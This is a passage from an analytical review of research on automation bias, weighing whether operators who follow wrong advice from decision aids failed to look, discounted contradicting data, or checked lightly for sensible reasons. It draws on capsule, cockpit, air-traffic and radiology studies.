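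Discounting predicts much the same pattern, because people can give wrong advice too much weight against the data but have nothing to weigh when advice is missing. So the experiment is compatible with a shared attentional mechanism but does not support it. Wickens and colleagues assigned the labels "automation bias" and "complacency" according to the kind of failure, so the labels do not show what either group was attending to. Each participant also experienced only one kind of failure, so the results cannot show whether the people who cope badly with missing advice are the same people who follow wrong advice, as a common cause would suggest.

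Bahner and colleagues ran a more direct test, though with only 24 students. During training, some of the students experienced the aid missing faults, while the rest were only told that it might fail. Those who had experienced misses became less complacent about the aid's alarms and made fewer omission errors, but they did not become less complacent about its diagnoses or make fewer commission errors.

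If both kinds of error came from a single general level of attentiveness, a lesson about missed alarms should have made students more careful with diagnoses too. With about a dozen students in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest benefit. Still, the result fits well with the recall experiment, in which students who saw one wrong diagnosis checked later diagnoses more thoroughly and followed fewer wrong ones. Students seem to learn which part of the aid to watch and keep trusting the rest. Attention may well be involved in both kinds of error, but if so, operators withdraw and regain it separately for each function of the aid.

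## The view that operators see the contradiction and discount or reinterpret it

An operator may also take in a reading well enough and then go wrong in deciding what to make of it. This could happen in three ways, which accounts of automation bias often run together. For a student who opens the low nitrogen flow, they would be:

- Discounting: the student sees the conflict but lets the aid's authority outweigh it.
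- Reinterpretation: the student takes the reading to agree with the aid, for example by seeing a low number as normal because the diagnosis led them to expect a normal one.
- Misunderstanding: the student reads the number correctly but doesn't realise that the diagnosis requires a different one.

In principle, a few questions would distinguish discounting, reinterpretation and misunderstanding. A student who discounted the reading would report a conflict, one who reinterpreted it would report a value that fits the diagnosis, and one who misunderstood it would report the right value and no conflict. Only discounting and reinterpretation are biases towards the aid. Misunderstanding produces commission errors because people who see no reason to object to the aid's answer usually accept it.

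### Pilots who remembered signs of a fire

The best evidence for reinterpretation comes from *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998). Airline pilots flew simulated flights in a cockpit with computer displays, with opportunities to make omission and commission errors. In one event, a false warning indicated an engine fire, and every pilot shut the engine down. Afterwards, 67% recalled other signs of a fire that had not been present.

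Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that the pilots said the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that most of them remembered having additional evidence.

In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) writes that a pilot in a modern cockpit often can't check the instruments against the world outside and has to judge whether they agree with one another. A pilot who expects them to agree may perceive an agreement that isn't there, which she calls false coherence. She suggests that experience can make this worse, because experienced pilots have firmer expectations.

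The false memories are hard to interpret because nobody knows when they formed. If they formed while the pilots were looking at the instruments, they are a case of reinterpretation. If they formed after the pilots shut the engine down, the pilots may only have been justifying their decision, and some may never have looked beyond the warning. Every pilot made the error, so there is also no group that caught it to compare them with.

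Mosier's other findings suggest that pilots do take contradictions seriously. In an experiment she ran with Sethi and others in 2007, pilots who encountered conflicting information took longer to reach a diagnosis, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. Time pressure made their search less thorough and their diagnoses less accurate. These less accurate diagnoses seem to come more from an incomplete search than from a settled preference for one source.

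### Wrong directives and perfect gauges

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) appears to describe the first experiment in Skitka's NASA report, the flight task with four gauges, since both had 80 students and the same design. The aid gave six wrong directives over the session, and the gauges or the map contradicted each one.

On average, students followed 3.92 of these six directives, or about 65%. Of the 39 students in the analysis, 38 followed at least one, and nine followed all six.

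These results look like good evidence for discounting, because students who saw a gauge contradict the aid had no reason to prefer the aid. All the students correctly recalled that the gauges were always accurate, and they guessed that the aid's directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

But the students may not have looked at the gauges, and their questionnaire answers fit both explanations. Students who thought the aid made their responses more accurate followed more wrong directives (r = 0.59), as we'd expect if they gave it too much weight. So did students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for monitoring (r = 0.66), as we'd expect if they had stopped checking. They answered these questions at the end, so some may have described the aid in a way that fit what they had just done.

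Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, modestly supports the view that commission errors are a problem of judgement. Telling students that they *must* verify every directive did not significantly reduce these errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each directive or having a second crew member. But students who learned about the two kinds of error and people's tendency to over-rely on aids followed 2.59 wrong directives on average, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training.

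If the students had only forgotten to look, the prompt should have helped. The training that did help was the only one that told them an aid could influence them too much. But students could have ignored the prompt, and the successful training also told them to verify, so it may have worked by giving them a better reason to look.

### Putting the contradiction in front of people

Skitka then tried to separate the explanations by putting both pieces of information in front of people, so they didn't need to look for them. People should still favour the computer if they discount gauges, but the preference should disappear if they only favoured it because they hadn't looked at the gauges.

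She asked 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft after a loud bang and a smell of smoke. The flight computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends turning it off. The gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The students first had to show that they understood what each source implied. They then made 18 choices between the engines. Across these choices, the computer and the gauges were each right 90%, 80% or 50% of the time, and the nearest airport was close or far away.

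Skitka scored each choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, so an unbiased group would average zero. The average was 0.01. Most students followed whichever source was more reliable. Two similar studies, one about a car with an overheating engine and one about a nuclear reactor, gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that commission errors come from failing to seek out other information, not from discounting it.

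Students in the aircraft study differed from the average. Their scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so some followed the gauges in about two-thirds of their choices and others followed the computer about as often. A minority might therefore favour an aid even when they know what the gauges show.

The bigger problem is that Skitka told the students how reliable each source was. Operators normally learn this from experience, and a long run of successes may be what leads them to trust an aid too much. The studies are good evidence that people have no general preference for computers over gauges, but much weaker evidence about how someone who has just watched an aid get 20 diagnoses right responds to one reading that doesn't fit.

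Students also showed a bias towards action in these scenarios. In the reactor study, the average was 0.36 when the computer indicated a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did, so students chose the source that indicated action a little over two-thirds of the time in both cases. In the car study, they were more willing to stop on weak evidence in a safe neighbourhood, where stopping had little downside.

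In Skitka's flight task, the aid always told people to do something, while the gauges usually implied that they should do nothing or something else. Some commission errors might therefore reflect a preference for acting, regardless of who or what recommends it. The same could be true of the pilots with the fire warning. That preference can't explain much in the capsule experiments, where the alarm was genuine and the student had to order some repair whatever the diagnosis.

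### Advice that contradicts what a pilot can feel

In Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 experiment, which Manzey and colleagues describe, the contradicting evidence was physical. Pilots flew a simulator through icing conditions, where they had to tell ice on the wings from ice on the tailplane and respond accordingly. One aid identified the type of icing, while another also recommended a response.

Pilots made more correct decisions with accurate aids than with no aid. They did worse with inaccurate aids than with none, mainly because they followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Skipped checks are a poor explanation, because pilots can feel an aircraft shake without checking anything. The pilots might still have been too busy to attend to what they felt, or the sensations might have been hard to interpret, in which case relying on the aid could have been sensible.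 A low number on a flow meter is much clearer evidence than the feel of the controls.

Wrong advice did more harm when it included a recommended response. This fits the idea that an aid gains authority as it takes over more of the decision, but later research has supported that idea only in part. Rovira and colleagues (2007) found a similar pattern in a command-and-control task, where accuracy fell most when a wrong aid recommended a single best option. Manzey's group found no such difference between their three aids. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found that people with the most automated aid spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses. But that aid acted on its own unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed interval, so the groups were under different time pressure.

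### How much doubt people accept before following or rejecting advice

A bias in judgement could also operate before anyone opens the data, by affecting how sure people want to be. Günzler and Manzey tested this in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems* (2013), using a monitoring task where participants could check the raw data behind a system's cues. The cues were right 90% of the time for one group and 10% of the time for the other.

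When there are only two possible states, a cue that is 90% wrong is as informative as one that is 90% right, because doing the opposite of what it indicates will be right 90% of the time. Both groups therefore faced a 10% chance of error if they didn't check. But the group with the mostly wrong cues put a lot of effort into checking, and the other group did not. People seem to accept a given amount of doubt when they comply with a cue, but not when they contradict it.

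The participants' checking almost exactly matched that in an earlier experiment with an "alarm system" and a riskier task. In this experiment the risk was low and the experimenters called the system an "assistant system", so neither danger nor the word "alarm" seems to explain the asymmetry, which Günzler and Manzey call a commission bias.

Another possible explanation is that people who keep getting wrong cues decide the system is broken and turn to the raw data, without working out that the opposite of a cue is likely to be right. The experiment also measured whether people checked, not how they weigh a contradiction once they have seen it. But if people demand more certainty to reject advice than to follow it, incomplete checking might itself result from a judgement, which would make the attentional and judgemental explanations harder to separate.

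### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing decisions made on uncertain evidence, gives a more precise account of the difference between lost attention and discounting. Suppose an operator looks at the data and forms an overall impression of how wrong the aid's advice looks, which we can treat as a number. The number is usually low when the advice is right and high when it is wrong, but it varies enough that the two ranges overlap. The operator rejects the advice if the number is above some threshold.

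Two quantities then determine what the operator does. Sensitivity, usually written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong advice produce, measured in standard deviations. The threshold, t, is how wrong the advice must look before the operator rejects it, measured in standard deviations above the average for right advice. If both sets of impressions follow a normal curve with the same spread, the operator follows right advice with probability Φ(t) and wrong advice with probability Φ(t − d′), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x.

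Lost attention lowers d′, because the operator takes in less of the information that separates right advice from wrong. Discounting raises t, because the operator sees the difference but demands more before acting on it. Here is an example with invented values:

| Operator | d′ | t | Follows wrong advice | Rejects right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 2 | 16% | 2.3% |
| Inattentive | 1.5 | 2 | 69% | 2.3% |
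| Discounting | 3 | 3.5 | 69% | 0.02% |

The inattentive and discounting operators follow wrong advice equally often, so counting commission errors can't distinguish them. They differ only in how often they reject correct advice. In the recall experiment, no student received more than 20 correct diagnoses in a row. Over 20 correct diagnoses, the inattentive operator would wrongly reject about 0.5 on average and the discounting operator almost none. One student's record would not be enough to show the difference, but the pooled records of 44 such students would contain about 20 wrong rejections if they were inattentive and probably none if they were discounting.

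In Skitka's first experiment, students responded correctly to about 94% of the events on which the aid was right and followed 65% of its wrong directives. If we treat every incorrect response to a right directive as a rejection, t is roughly 1.6 and d′ roughly 1.2. That d′ is low for people who could see gauges that were never wrong.

Whether t is too high depends on how reliable the aid is. If the aid is right with probability r and both kinds of mistake cost the same, the threshold that minimises mistakes is

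t* = d′/2 + ln(r / (1 − r)) / d′.

With r = 0.94 and d′ = 1.2, the error-minimizing threshold t* is about 2.9. Someone with sensitivity as low as these students apparently had would have made the fewest mistakes by following nearly every directive. The students were more willing to reject the aid than that, so the problem seems to be their sensitivity rather than their threshold.

This calculation is crude because some of the wrong responses were probably slips or missed events, and the average combines students who may have behaved very differently. A student who ignored the gauges two-thirds of the time and read them perfectly the rest of the time would produce much the same figures as one who always read them vaguely.

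Low sensitivity doesn't prove inattention either, because a student who reinterprets a low reading as normal, or doesn't understand what it implies, also loses the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Signal detection analysis can distinguish discounting from inattention, reinterpretation and misunderstanding, but it can't distinguish those three from one another.

### Adding time to the model

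Evidence-accumulation models also account for how long decisions take. In the best-known version, the diffusion model, evidence builds up noisily until it reaches one of two boundaries, which here are "follow" and "reject". The average speed at which it moves towards the correct boundary is called the drift. Inattention would reduce the drift. Trust in the aid could move the starting point closer to "follow", so that accepting the advice takes less evidence and rejecting it takes more.

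In the three-aid experiment, only the students who rejected the wrong diagnosis slowed down. The diffusion model predicts that those who accepted it would keep a steady pace even if they were fully attentive. If the evidence is as strong when the aid is wrong as when it is right, and the starting point and boundaries stay the same, wrong acceptances take as long on average as right ones. Reversing the drift changes how often the evidence reaches "follow", but not how long it takes when it does.

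Suppose an attentive operator starts one-eighth of the way from the "follow" boundary to the "reject" boundary. With a suitably strong drift, this operator accepts over 99% of correct diagnoses and 47% of wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis takes about five times as long as accepting it, because the evidence must accumulate much further. With the same drift and a starting point halfway between the two, the operator would accept under 5% of wrong diagnoses.

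A bias towards the aid can produce the whole pattern without any loss of attention. An inattentive student would also keep a steady pace, so the timing doesn't rule out inattention. The slow rejections are a little more informative, because a student who started halfway between accepting and rejecting a diagnosis would take equally long to do either. They suggest either that students start out close to accepting the diagnosis or, as Manzey and colleagues propose, that they think more after noticing something odd.

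Manzey and colleagues compared average times and did not fit a model of this kind. Fitting one would require the full distribution of decision times across many correct and incorrect diagnoses, which is difficult to collect when only the first failure comes as a surprise.

### How far five people can carry the reply

The main objection to the discounting explanation is that only one of the five students in the recall experiment who checked everything and still erred could report the contradiction. With so few people, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 4% to 62%, so discounting could be rare among such errors or account for more than half of them.

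The other four students' errors aren't clear evidence of inattention either. The three who recalled a normal flow may have reinterpreted the reading, and the fourth may have misunderstood how two readings were related. All five errors can therefore be explained without inattention, although inattention explains four of them just as well.

The students who rejected the diagnosis are better evidence against discounting. Of these 77, 73 could recall all the necessary readings they had checked. Including the one student who knew of the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, about 74 students had apparently taken in what they had checked, and only one of them made the error (1.4%, with an interval from 0.2% to 7%).

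This figure is probably too low, because the students answered the recall questions after they had decided. It also comes from a task with unambiguous readings, and discounting is easier when the evidence is ambiguous, as the feel of an iced-up aircraft is.

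## The view that light checking of a reliable aid is reasonable

Inattention and discounting are faults in the operator, but checking an aid lightly because it is nearly always right may not be, even though the operator will sometimes follow a wrong diagnosis. In the three-aid experiment, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly before it got one wrong. A student who confirmed every diagnosis without opening any readings would have been right 95% of the time. Students who worked without an aid were right about 91% of the time over the same blocks. The aided students were right about 98% of the time, even though 18 of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis.

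### How much monitoring is enough

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made the general case for this view in 2000, and Moray returned to it in 2003. They objected to researchers calling people complacent for missing failures in automation they were monitoring. They argued that a missed failure is weak evidence of how well someone was monitoring, because even an ideal monitor has to divide time between displays and will sometimes be looking at another one when a failure appears.

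Suppose a display shows each failure for 10 seconds, and the operator's other work is important enough that the best schedule is one glance at that display every 20 seconds. An operator who keeps to this schedule will miss half the failures, and a researcher who counts only misses will call that operator complacent.

Moray proposed instead to compare how often people look with how often an ideal monitor would look. People who look less often than the ideal are complacent, and people who look more often are sceptical. Moray called behaviour that matches the ideal "eutactic". By this definition, a person can be complacent without missing anything if no failure occurs.

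The notion of an ideal rate comes from research on how people watch dials. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, describe an experiment in which John Senders had five people watch six dials. The rate at which they looked at a dial rose linearly with its bandwidth, a measure of how fast its pointer can move. This is roughly what they should have done, because a slow pointer can't move far between two glances.

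How often to check is harder to learn for an aid's diagnoses than for a pointer. A pointer changes continuously, so a person monitoring it can learn how often to look at it, but an aid may fail only once in a session and without warning. The ideal rate of checking depends on how often the aid is wrong, how much harm a wrong diagnosis causes and how much effort a check takes.

Moray and Inagaki also said that to call behaviour complacent is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the design of the system (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation-safety consultancy Aerossurance). In the capsule, for example, a check would take less effort if the relevant numbers appeared beside the diagnosis.

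### What a check is worth

A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c,

where p is the probability that the aid is wrong, d is the probability that the check would reveal this, L is the cost of following a wrong diagnosis, and c is the cost of the check.

We can estimate this roughly for the capsule, counting only time. A wrong repair wastes 60 seconds, and finding the real fault might take another minute, so L is about 120 seconds. If p is 5% and d is 90%, a check saves about 5 seconds on average. Students with the most automated aid took 21 seconds from the alarm to the repair order. Even if they spent only half of that time checking, the check took about twice as much time as it saved.

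Safety matters as well as time when a space capsule's oxygen supply is at stake. With these figures, a ten-second check is worthwhile once a wrong repair does as much harm as losing about four minutes, and for a real crew it would surely do more. But the participants were students in a laboratory, and Manzey and colleagues paid them €70 for completing the study, so it isn't clear how much a wrong repair mattered to them.

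The same calculation gives a very different answer for a student who has already opened the decisive reading, because taking in the number requires perhaps one more second. That second is worthwhile if a wrong repair loses the student more than about 22 seconds, and it loses them at least 60. So the effort of checking can justify leaving a reading closed much more easily than it can justify opening one without taking in the number. Someone who wanted to save effort sensibly would open fewer readings and read the ones they opened.

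There is one exception. The experimenters had told the students to check, and a student who mainly wanted to comply could do so with little effort by opening readings without taking them in, though this would not help test the diagnosis.

### How far one glance should move someone

The argument for light checking also applies to people who notice something odd. A quick glance can be mistaken and the aid has a strong record, so one apparent contradiction may not be enough reason to reject the diagnosis.

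Suppose, using invented numbers, that the aid is wrong 5% of the time. When a reading contradicts the diagnosis, a person who glances at it notices the contradiction 90% of the time. When a reading does not contradict the diagnosis, the person still thinks it does 5% of the time, because they misread the number or misremember the normal value.

Out of 10,000 diagnoses, 500 are wrong, and a glance reveals a contradiction in 450 of them. A glance also suggests a contradiction in 475 of the 9,500 correct diagnoses. So when a glance suggests a contradiction, the probability that the aid is wrong is 450 out of 925, or about 49%. An operator who then thinks "it's probably me" would be right slightly more than half the time.

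This doesn't justify confirming the diagnosis, though. A second, independent glance would again suggest a contradiction in 405 of the 450 real cases but only about 24 of the 475 mistaken ones. If it does, the probability that the aid is wrong rises to about 94%, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to about 9%. Someone who confirms the diagnosis after the first glance has a 49% chance of being wrong. Looking again takes a few seconds, and going by the result reduces that chance to about 7%.

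How many looks a person needs depends on the aid's record and on how often a glance raises a false alarm:

| Aid is wrong | Glance suggests a contradiction that isn't there | Probability the aid is wrong after one apparent contradiction | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 49% | 94% |
| 5% | 1% | 83% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 5% | 15% | 77% |
| 1% | 1% | 48% | 99% |

An aid that is wrong 1% of the time deserves more trust than one that is wrong 5% of the time, but the reliability of the glance matters just as much. In the capsule, the nitrogen flow was far below standard and the students had trained for hours, so they should rarely have mistaken a normal flow for such a low one. Their situation is probably closer to the second row than the first. In that row, a single glance is good evidence against the aid.

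The calculation also assumes that the second glance is independent of the first. Looking at the same number again won't help someone who has misremembered the normal flow, and it won't reveal a defective flow meter. A different reading, such as the history graph, is a better test.

The students who caught the wrong diagnosis seem to have done something like this, since they slowed down, either to look again or to think for longer. The students who followed it kept their usual pace, so if any of them noticed a contradiction, they treated it as needing no further thought, which the aid's good record can't justify.

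### Whether the students fell below a fair standard

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey agreed with Moray that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency. But they replied that the capsule experiments had compared what students opened with a normative model of what they needed to open, and many students opened less than the model required.

This answers part of the objection. The verification score doesn't depend on whether the aid was right, so a student can get a low score without making an error, as Moray's definition requires.

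However, the normative model lists the readings that settle whether a diagnosis is correct. It doesn't account for the effort of checking or the reliability of the aid, so it would require the same readings for an aid that is wrong half the time and one that is wrong once in a million diagnoses. Students who check fewer readings than the model lists have made an inconclusive check, but that doesn't show they should have checked more.

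Manzey and colleagues accept some light checking. They describe it as a kind of optimisation when students in the three-aid experiment stopped opening readings that were useful but not necessary. But they think it resembled complacency when students with the most automated aid skipped the interventions needed to test the most complex diagnoses. Those interventions were the most laborious part of the check, so someone weighing effort against risk would also skip them first. Whether skipping them was optimisation or complacency depends on how serious a wrong repair would be, which the normative model leaves out.

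*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models a flight simulation in which a computer runs one of several tasks, and assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention among them. When the model was applied to data from an earlier experiment, the results were mixed for Moray's side. People using automation whose reliability was constant and high monitored it less efficiently than they could have, so they fell short even of a standard that takes costs into account. But they became more efficient over time, and they should have become less efficient if growing complacency had caused their poor monitoring.

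The best strategy in this model was also the same however reliable the automation was, which counts against the idea that a more reliable aid always needs less checking. This could happen if missing a failure is so much worse than the effort of a glance that frequent checking is worthwhile at any realistic level of reliability.

The better defence of the normative model is that the experimenters had told the students to check the diagnoses before ordering a repair. Students who agreed to do this could not then decide that it wasn't worth the trouble. The check was also their main contribution to the diagnosis, since the aid could diagnose the other 95% of faults correctly without them. If an employer keeps a person in the system to catch rare errors, their rarity is a poor excuse for missing them.

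Still, a student who ignores an instruction may be disobedient without being inattentive or irrational. The instruction was also less demanding than the model, because people can check a diagnosis without opening every reading that could settle it.

This doesn't help much with the students who opened everything and still erred, because they met the normative standard. Calling them complacent would require a standard for how carefully a person should read a number, and the verification score doesn't provide one.

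### Which errors this view explains

The view is strongest as an explanation of why some students left necessary readings closed. It also correctly predicts that people will check more after seeing the aid fail. A simple way to estimate a failure rate from a short record is to add one to the number of failures and two to the number of trials, then divide the first by the second. After 20 correct diagnoses and no wrong ones, the estimate is 1 in 22, or about 5%. After an early failure followed by 20 correct diagnoses, it is 2 in 23, or about 9%. So the students in the recall experiment who had seen a failure had reason to be more careful for the whole session, and they were, even after their trust had largely recovered.

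The comparison between short and long runs of correct diagnoses fits this view less well. By the same rule, the estimated failure rate after only five correct diagnoses is 1 in 7, or 14%, so students should have been warier after five than after 20. The rule ignores the practice trials and the experimenters' assurance that the aid was highly reliable, both of which would narrow the gap. Errors were, if anything, more common after the shorter run, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

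People can also rely on a record that is far too short. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a British railway in 2015, when track workers walked back from lunch while the line was open to trains. They had done the same walk earlier without incident and assumed it would be fine again. One uneventful walk is hardly any evidence that a railway line is safe, but 18 correct diagnoses in a row are reasonable evidence that an aid is good.

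Günzler and Manzey found that people checked mostly wrong cues much more than mostly right ones, though both were equally informative. This is harder to explain as a sensible way to save effort. If the stakes, the effort and the risk were the same, at least one group was checking too much or too little.

The view also poorly fits the one student who knew that the readings contradicted the aid. He had opened all the necessary readings, and they unequivocally contradicted the diagnosis, though he might have thought that the aid's record outweighed them.

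The three students who reported a normal nitrogen flow are the most difficult case for this view. It can explain why they might have glanced carelessly at the flow meter, and such a glance will sometimes miss things. It can even explain their answer, since "standard" was a sensible guess for anyone who had taken in nothing. But that explanation assumes they looked at the number without processing it. The aid's reliability would then be a reason for their inattention rather than an alternative explanation, and not a very good reason, since reading a number already on the screen would have taken about a second.

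## Eye-tracking and checking records from cockpits, radar rooms and clinics

Unlike the Berlin students, pilots, air traffic controllers and doctors have years of practice. The data they need usually stay in view, so researchers have mostly used eye trackers to find out whether they looked. The results are good evidence that experienced people can look at an indication and fail to act on it, but much weaker evidence about commission errors, because in many of these studies nobody received a wrong recommendation.

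### Pilots who looked at the mode indicator

The closest counterpart to the nitrogen flow is in the simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens. An airliner's autopilot has many modes, and a small indicator on the main flight display shows the active ones in a few letters. Pilots have to read it to know what the aircraft will do next.

In the study described in *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, completed a simulated one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The flight included events that should prompt a pilot to check the indicator, such as a late runway change or a new cruising altitude. At three points the researchers also changed the indicator artificially to see whether the pilot would notice. They recorded the pilots' eye fixations throughout and tested their understanding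 of the automation afterwards.

In one event, the autopilot was in a mode called VNAV ALT during cruise. In this mode, the aircraft stays level when it reaches the point where it should start to descend, so the pilot has to change to VNAV PTH first. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode in time. Nine of the other 16 had fixated the indicator while it showed the wrong mode but did nothing about it.

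If the four successful pilots also looked at the indicator, 13 pilots looked and nine of them (69%, 95% interval 42% to 87%) failed to act.

It is less clear what the nine pilots missed. VNAV ALT and VNAV PTH begin with the same four letters, so a pilot who expected to see "VNAV" could easily have found it and read no further. Others may have read the whole label without knowing that the aircraft would stay level. Sarter and colleagues concluded that pilots sometimes did not process the indicator deeply enough to see what it implied, and that gaps in their understanding of the more complex modes contributed to the problem. Misunderstanding is therefore a more plausible explanation here than for the students in the capsule, who had passed a test on the system.

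Discounting looks unlikely because many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why. A pilot who had noticed the mode and decided that it didn't matter would probably have worked out the reason.

These errors were closer to omissions and were not commission errors. The pilots were relying on the autopilot to start the descent, and nothing warned them that it wouldn't. No aid had indicated that the mode was right, and the indicator they failed to act on was accurate. The study therefore supports the idea that people can look at a reading without taking in what it means, but it can't be used to estimate how often a wrong recommendation has that effect.

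Pilots also miss many events unrelated to advice. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, pooled 25 sets of results from cockpit simulations in which something unexpected happened, such as an aircraft straying onto the runway or a warning light coming on. Pilots missed the first unexpected event of an experiment 48% of the time and later ones 29% of the time. The miss rate fell from 50% to 23% for events outside the window but stayed at 41% for events inside the cockpit.

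Much of this seems to depend on where pilots look. Several of the studies with surprises outside the window used a display that draws the planned route as a highway in the sky, which keeps pilots looking down. Wickens and colleagues built a model that predicts what people will notice from how conspicuous and expected an event is, and from the effort and value of looking there. Its predictions correlated well with the pooled miss rates (r = 0.73). A model based largely on where people look can therefore account for much of what pilots miss, without assuming that they looked at something and failed to see it.

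### Controllers who looked less at the radar

Air traffic controllers provide the main evidence on the other side. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers an aid that detected conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. The aid improved their performance when it was reliable. When it was imperfect, controllers detected one particular conflict better without it, and those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less with the aid than without it.

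The fixation record in this experiment seems to show much of what went wrong. The controllers who missed the conflict had looked away from the radar, which supplied the raw data. This is the overt form of lost attention in Parasuraman and Manzey's account, and it led to an omission error.

Controllers may also look less at the rest of the radar because they are checking the aid. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, studied real cases over Sweden in 2011 and 2012 in which aircraft came closer than the rules allow, although the conflict detection tool was working as designed. They suggest that controllers may face a trade-off between searching for conflicts themselves and examining the possible conflicts the tool presents. If so, a controller who checks every suggestion thoroughly could make fewer commission errors but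 more omission errors, by missing conflicts the tool hasn't listed.

Something similar can happen to radiologists who use software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, point out that explaining away false marks takes time and effort, which can leave less for the rest of the image. In their own research, such software made some readers worse on some cases, and could do so even when readers said they mistrusted it.

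Alberdi and colleagues describe three routes by which the software could lead a reader to miss a cancer:

- The reader searches the image less completely.
- The reader gives the marks more weight than the designers intended, for example by deciding to recall a patient for tests and then changing the decision because the software marked nothing.
- The reader demands stronger evidence before recalling a patient whose image has no marks. A moderately suspicious feature that would once have led to a recall no longer does.

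Only the first is a failure to look. In the other two, the reader may see the feature but judge it differently because of the software, which is effectively discounting. Omission errors can therefore come from changed judgment as well as from lapses of attention, which Skitka thought explained them. An eye tracker would record a reader with a raised threshold as having inspected the cancer.

### Sorting missed findings by dwell time

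Radiology has a long-established method for using gaze to explain such misses, associated with the radiologist Harold Kundel and the psychologist Calvin Nodine. Researchers record a reader's eye movements over an image, find the abnormalities the reader failed to report, and sort them by how long the eyes stayed there:

1. If the eyes never came near the abnormality, the miss is a search error.
2. If they landed on it only briefly, it is a recognition error. The reader looked at the right place but did not recognise the abnormality as anything worth examining.
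3. If they stayed longer than a threshold, often about a second, it is a decision error. The reader presumably noticed something there and judged it harmless.

These categories seem to fit the dispute about commission errors. Search errors would correspond to incomplete verification, recognition errors to looking without seeing, and decision errors to discounting the contradicting data. If so, a researcher could settle the dispute by using an eye tracker to measure how long people looked at that data.

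The search category is the most useful of the three, because people seldom take in something they haven't looked at. The classification has also shown that radiologists don't miss findings only because they fail to look in the right place. *The Art of Medicine*, an article on teaching radiologists to look at images, notes that missed findings are often in regions where the radiologist's eyes dwelt for longer.

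The distinction between recognition and decision errors rests on a much weaker inference, from how long a person looked at something to what they were thinking. Mumaw and Billman list several reasons why gaze may not match attention. Pilots sometimes let their minds wander while facing an instrument, or listen to a complicated radio message while their eyes rest on a display. They can also pick up useful information through peripheral vision. And short fixations may be a sign of expertise, since skilled pilots need less time to read an instrument.

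| What the eye tracker records | Usual label | What else could have happened |
|---|---|---|
| The eyes never reach the finding | Search error | The person noticed it in peripheral vision and dismissed it |
| A brief look | Recognition error | An expert took it in at a glance and decided that it didn't matter |
| A long look | Decision error | The person was thinking about something else, or never worked out what they were seeing |

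A person may therefore discount information after a brief look, or look at it for a long time without attending to it, which is the reverse of what the labels imply. A one-second threshold may be reasonable for a faint spot on a lung, but a trained student can read a single number in much less time. In the capsule, the rule would classify a student who saw a low flow, blamed a faulty sensor and moved on within half a second as having failed to recognise the low flow.

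The advice also changes the gaze that researchers want to interpret. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays with computer marks, found that readers located lesions sooner and looked at those lesions for longer when the marks were shown. It also describes an experiment by Gommers and colleagues, in which readers of mammograms with AI support spent more time looking at the lesions, looked at less of the breast and diagnosed more accurately. A mark draws the eyes whether or not anything is wrong at that spot, so if a reader looks at a harmless marked spot for two seconds before agreeing with the aid, the mark alone may explain the long look.

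In a well-known experiment, Drew, Võ and Wolfe tracked the gaze of 24 radiologists who were looking for nodules in CT scans of the lungs. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* recounts that about 83% of the radiologists, or 20 of the 24, failed to report it. Drew and colleagues claimed only that most of those who missed the gorilla had looked at it, but *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction* states that all of the radiologists had.

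Gaze is informative in the gorilla study because the missed object was so strange that the radiologists almost certainly did not notice it and then dismiss it as clinically unimportant. A wrong diagnosis from an aid, however, is plausible by design, so someone could easily look at the evidence against it, hesitate and accept it anyway. The radiologists also had no computer advice, so their error was not a commission error.

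Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with other measures. An experimenter can briefly hide the display and ask the pilot to state a current value, which avoids much of the problem with memory and hindsight. A knowledge test shows whether the pilot would understand the value, and the pilot's action shows whether they used it. If Sarter and colleagues had hidden the indicator just after a pilot fixated on it, the answer "VNAV ALT" would have pointed to a gap in knowledge and "VNAV PTH" to a failure to read it. However, pilots who expect such questions may start monitoring in order to answer them.

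### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

Studies of clinicians with AI advice come closer to measuring commission errors, because researchers can make the advice wrong on purpose. These studies often find many errors. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

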